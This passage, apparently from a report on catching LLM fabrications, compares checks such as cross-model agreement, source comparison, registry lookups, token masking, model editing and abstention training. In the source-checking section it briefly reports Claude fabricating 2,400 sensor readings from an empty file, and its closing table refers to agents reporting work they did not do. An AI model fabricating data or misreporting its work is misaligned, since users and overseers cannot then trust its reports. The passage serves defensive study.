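Here s is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the wrong answer that other models also tend to give. If four models are all wrong on the same 20% of questions, they all give the same wrong answer on 1.25% of questions when s is 0.5, and on about 13% when s is 0.9. The measured share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer was zero on two mathematics competitions, 3% on the science questions (6 of 198) and 14.3% on a test with up to ten options per question.

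Different models make the same mistake less often when the answer is free text. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same error every time on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. A second model would also flag most invented package names as suspicious, since few of the names in Churilov's test came from all five models. But those few accounted for a large share of all mentions of invented packages, so cross-checking between models is weakest against the inventions that users see most often.

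### Checking against the input

If the model had a document or data file to work from, the best check is usually to compare its output with that source. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that does this even when several attempts at a task all agree. The system recalculates figures from the raw inputs, compares labels with the source and looks for requirements that every attempt missed.

Opening the sensor file would have shown that it was empty and that Claude had fabricated the 2,400 readings, no matter how often Claude repeated them. Searching the Nvidia excerpt for "1011 million" would have shown that the mixed model's cash flow figure was unsupported. The search has to cover other formats, such as "1.011 billion", and it misses real figures that the model attached to the wrong item. Both checks work only if someone keeps the source, which is a particular problem with agents that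 delete or overwrite their working files.

### Looking things up

Many fabrications have no source document to compare with, so the checker has to find evidence. *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of evidence matters. The researchers had GPT-4o make one small change to each of 646 correct medical answers, such as changing "with" to "without", and asked models to distinguish the altered answers from the originals.

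A strong model scored 91% when given the passage that supported the correct answer. No method scored much above 60% without that passage, and the strong model fell to about 35% when given a wrong one. These scores are macro F1, which averages performance on true and altered answers. A checker that gave the same verdict every time would score 33.3%, so the model may have been rejecting nearly everything the wrong passage did not support. Reviewers with biomedical training scored only 53.3% using passages that a search had retrieved.

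The test is harder than ordinary fact-checking, because the researchers kept only alterations that had already fooled an AI judge. It still shows that a search can make a checker worse. When the checker declined to judge cases where the passage was a poor match for the question, its score rose from 61% to 74%, but people would have to check the declined cases.

Names are easier to look up than medical claims, because a package is either in the registry or not. But a lookup shows only that something with that name exists now. An invented package passes as soon as an attacker registers it, and a phantom paper passes once enough people have cited it for an index to list it. A fabrication can also pass a web search if someone has planted pages about it, as with bixonimania.

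Checking dates can help. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff. A package that someone registers because a model invented its name comes after that date, so it fails the test. However, the test also rejects good new packages that a model might find by searching, and it stops working when a newer model with a later cutoff suggests the same name. For references, the equivalent is to open the article on the publisher's site and compare its authors and title with those in the reference, since a citation count shows only that other people cited the reference.

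### Defences against invented packages

Developers can also try to stop a model from producing invented names. The table gives the share of nonexistent packages among those recommended, before and after each defence. The studies used different models and prompts, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Defence | Before | After | Cost or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing only listed names | 3.3–8.4% | 0% | Took 7–28% longer and covered only install commands |
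| Fine-tuning DeepSeek-Coder on real packages | 16.1% | 2.7% | Score on a coding test fell from 72.6% to 45.7% |
| Editing a small part of the model | 44.2% | 15.3% | Much weaker in code generation (26.2% to 22.8%) |
| Adding package information to the prompt | 29.7% | 18.1% | JavaScript rate rose by 12.7 percentage points |
| Asking the model to revise its answer | 29.7% | 25.6% | Needed repeated generation |

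The first method comes from *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose software holds a list of 706,618 package names from PyPI. When a model begins a name after "pip install", the software allows only tokens that could continue it towards a listed name and sets the probability of all others to zero. The name can end only when it matches an entry in full.

The absence of invented packages therefore follows from the design, provided that the list is correct. If an attacker's package is on the list, the software allows it. The mask also works from left to right. If a task calls for Protocol Buffers, the model may start to write "google-protobuf", which is not a listed package. Once it has written "google-", it can only finish with a listed name that begins that way, which may have nothing to do with the task. The tests did not measure how well the packages suited the task.

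The tests also did not cover requirements files or automated coding agents. Blocking tokens requires control over how the model generates text, so a customer of a closed model would have to check package names before installation instead.

Model editing is less strict but works inside the model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found the five components that most affected the preference for invented over real names. They then trained small additions to those components on 50 prompts that had often produced invented names. The models improved on new prompts of the same kind, which suggests that they had not simply memorised the 50. The effect on code was small, possibly because invented names entered through import lines, which the training did not cover.

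The last two rows of the table come from *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested eight small models in four programming languages. Extra package information greatly reduced fabrication in Ruby and Rust, but it raised Gemma 3 1B's fabrication rate in JavaScript from 33.7% to 60.9%. Prompts that already contained fabricated names raised the rate by up to 45 percentage points, and in Ruby 81–95% of the packages recommended in response did not exist. A user could write such a prompt by accident when asking about a package name from another chatbot's answer.

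### Teaching a model to abstain

Training a model to abstain can keep a default fabrication from reaching the user, but the model may then decline to answer about things that exist. In Jung and Gonen's benchmark, some models that rarely fabricated also abstained more on real concepts, and Ahmed and colleagues' training made models decline some valid images.

Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how often scans are missing. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 scans fail to arrive, and training cuts the rate of mirages in those cases from 60% to 10%, preventing 50 invented reports. If the model also declines 3.5% of the 9,900 valid scans, the lowest rate that Ahmed and colleagues reported, about 350 patients get no answer. A program that confirms a file has arrived before calling the model would prevent all of these mirages without making the model decline valid scans. Training is more useful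 for blank or mismatched images, which such a program may not recognise.

Training that only penalises fabrications can also stop a model from naming real items. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues removed the part of their method that rewards real packages, Qwen 3 stopped naming packages altogether. An older editing method had a similar effect on Llama 3.1, reducing the share of its answers with at least one real package from 81.5% to 1.1%. Both models would look successful if judged only by their fabrication rate, so a test of abstention has to include real items.

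A model can also keep giving an answer it strongly favors by default, even when wrong answers are penalized. When a model attaches a caveat to a fabrication, a program that processes the output can drop the caveat before anyone reads it.

### Lists of known inventions

Once researchers have found a default, a filter can search for it. This works well for a phrase with no legitimate use, such as "vegetative electron microscopy", or for a placeholder such as "Firstname Lastname". It is riskier for a value that could be correct. A real company could have an operating cash flow of USD 1011 million, and a few of the invented package names Churilov reported became real packages within months.

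A list of known fabrications misses new defaults because it contains only what someone has already seen. The most common sum differed between Li and Liu's two main fine-tuned models, so a filter built from one model's output could have missed the other's. Any further training could change these defaults again.

A list of names to avoid can also grow during use. In one method that Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested for comparison, software checked each package name, added the invalid ones to the list and asked the model to try again, up to five times. The share of answers with an invented package fell from 85% to about 60%. The models often replaced a blocked name with another invented one.

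The next table matches the main kinds of template to the checks that suit them.

| What recurs | Check that works | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a non-existent term | Search for the exact name and read the sources | Terms with convincing planted sources |
| Diagnosis of a missing image | Confirm that a file arrived and opens | Blank or mismatched images |
| Package name | Look up the name and the date of its first release | Older malicious packages, and real ones that do not suit the task |
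| Reference | Open the work itself and compare every field | Real works that do not support the claim |
| Sum of money in a summary | Search the source document for the figure | Real figures attached to the wrong item |
| Report of work an agent did not do | Open the input files, rerun the code and read the logs | Steps that left no record |
| Known phrase or placeholder | Filter with a list | Any new wording or value |
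| Stock scenario in changing words | Compare many outputs with the real range of cases | A single plausible case |
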